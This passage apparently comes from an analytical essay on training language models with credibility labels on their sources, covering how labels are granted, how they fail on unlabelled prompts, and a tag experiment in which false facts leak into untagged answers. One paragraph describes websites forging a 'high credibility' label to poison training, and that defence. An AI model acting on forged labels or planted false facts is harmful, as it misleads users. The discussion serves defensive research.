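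Rating each sentence for truth is harder than rating a site, because the grader has to check every claim instead of judging the site once from its record. A compromise would be to rate each site separately on each subject. This needs far fewer judgments than rating sentences and still distinguishes the forum's advice on lenses from its advice on drugs.

### Wrong and forged labels

A model trained to follow credibility labels will also follow them when they are wrong, as the false facts in the tag experiment show. Pan and colleagues present the flexibility of labels as an advantage, and suggest giving higher credibility to documents that match a user's interests or search history. The labels would then favour what the user likes, whether or not it is accurate.

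A website could also forge a label by printing "high credibility" at the top of its own pages. Developers can make this harder by using special tokens as labels, as Korbak and colleagues did, and removing those tokens from outside text. These steps wouldn't help if the page deceived the grader.

### Text with no label

Users seldom attach a label to their questions, and a model that has seen only labelled text may do badly without one. Khalifa and colleagues' model answered questions much less accurately when every training document had begun with an identifier, and so did Gao and colleagues' model when it was trained only on pages with web addresses. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that includes the experiments with "good" and "bad" markers, also suggests that unlabelled text is unfamiliar to a model trained on marked text.

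The simplest remedy is for the developer to add the label automatically, as Korbak and colleagues did with "good". Another is to leave some of the training data unlabelled. Korbak and colleagues report that later work reduced toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data.

Including examples without a label in training can also keep the label's effect from spreading to prompts that lack it. In the tag experiment, models trained only on tagged documents gave answers based on false facts at a rate of 0.56 even with no tag in the prompt. The researchers avoided this by choosing a low learning rate and adding ordinary questions paired with the original model's answers. These questions had no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag. A developer using reliability labels would instead want the preference for reliable sources to remain when the label is gone, and none of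 these studies tests whether it does.
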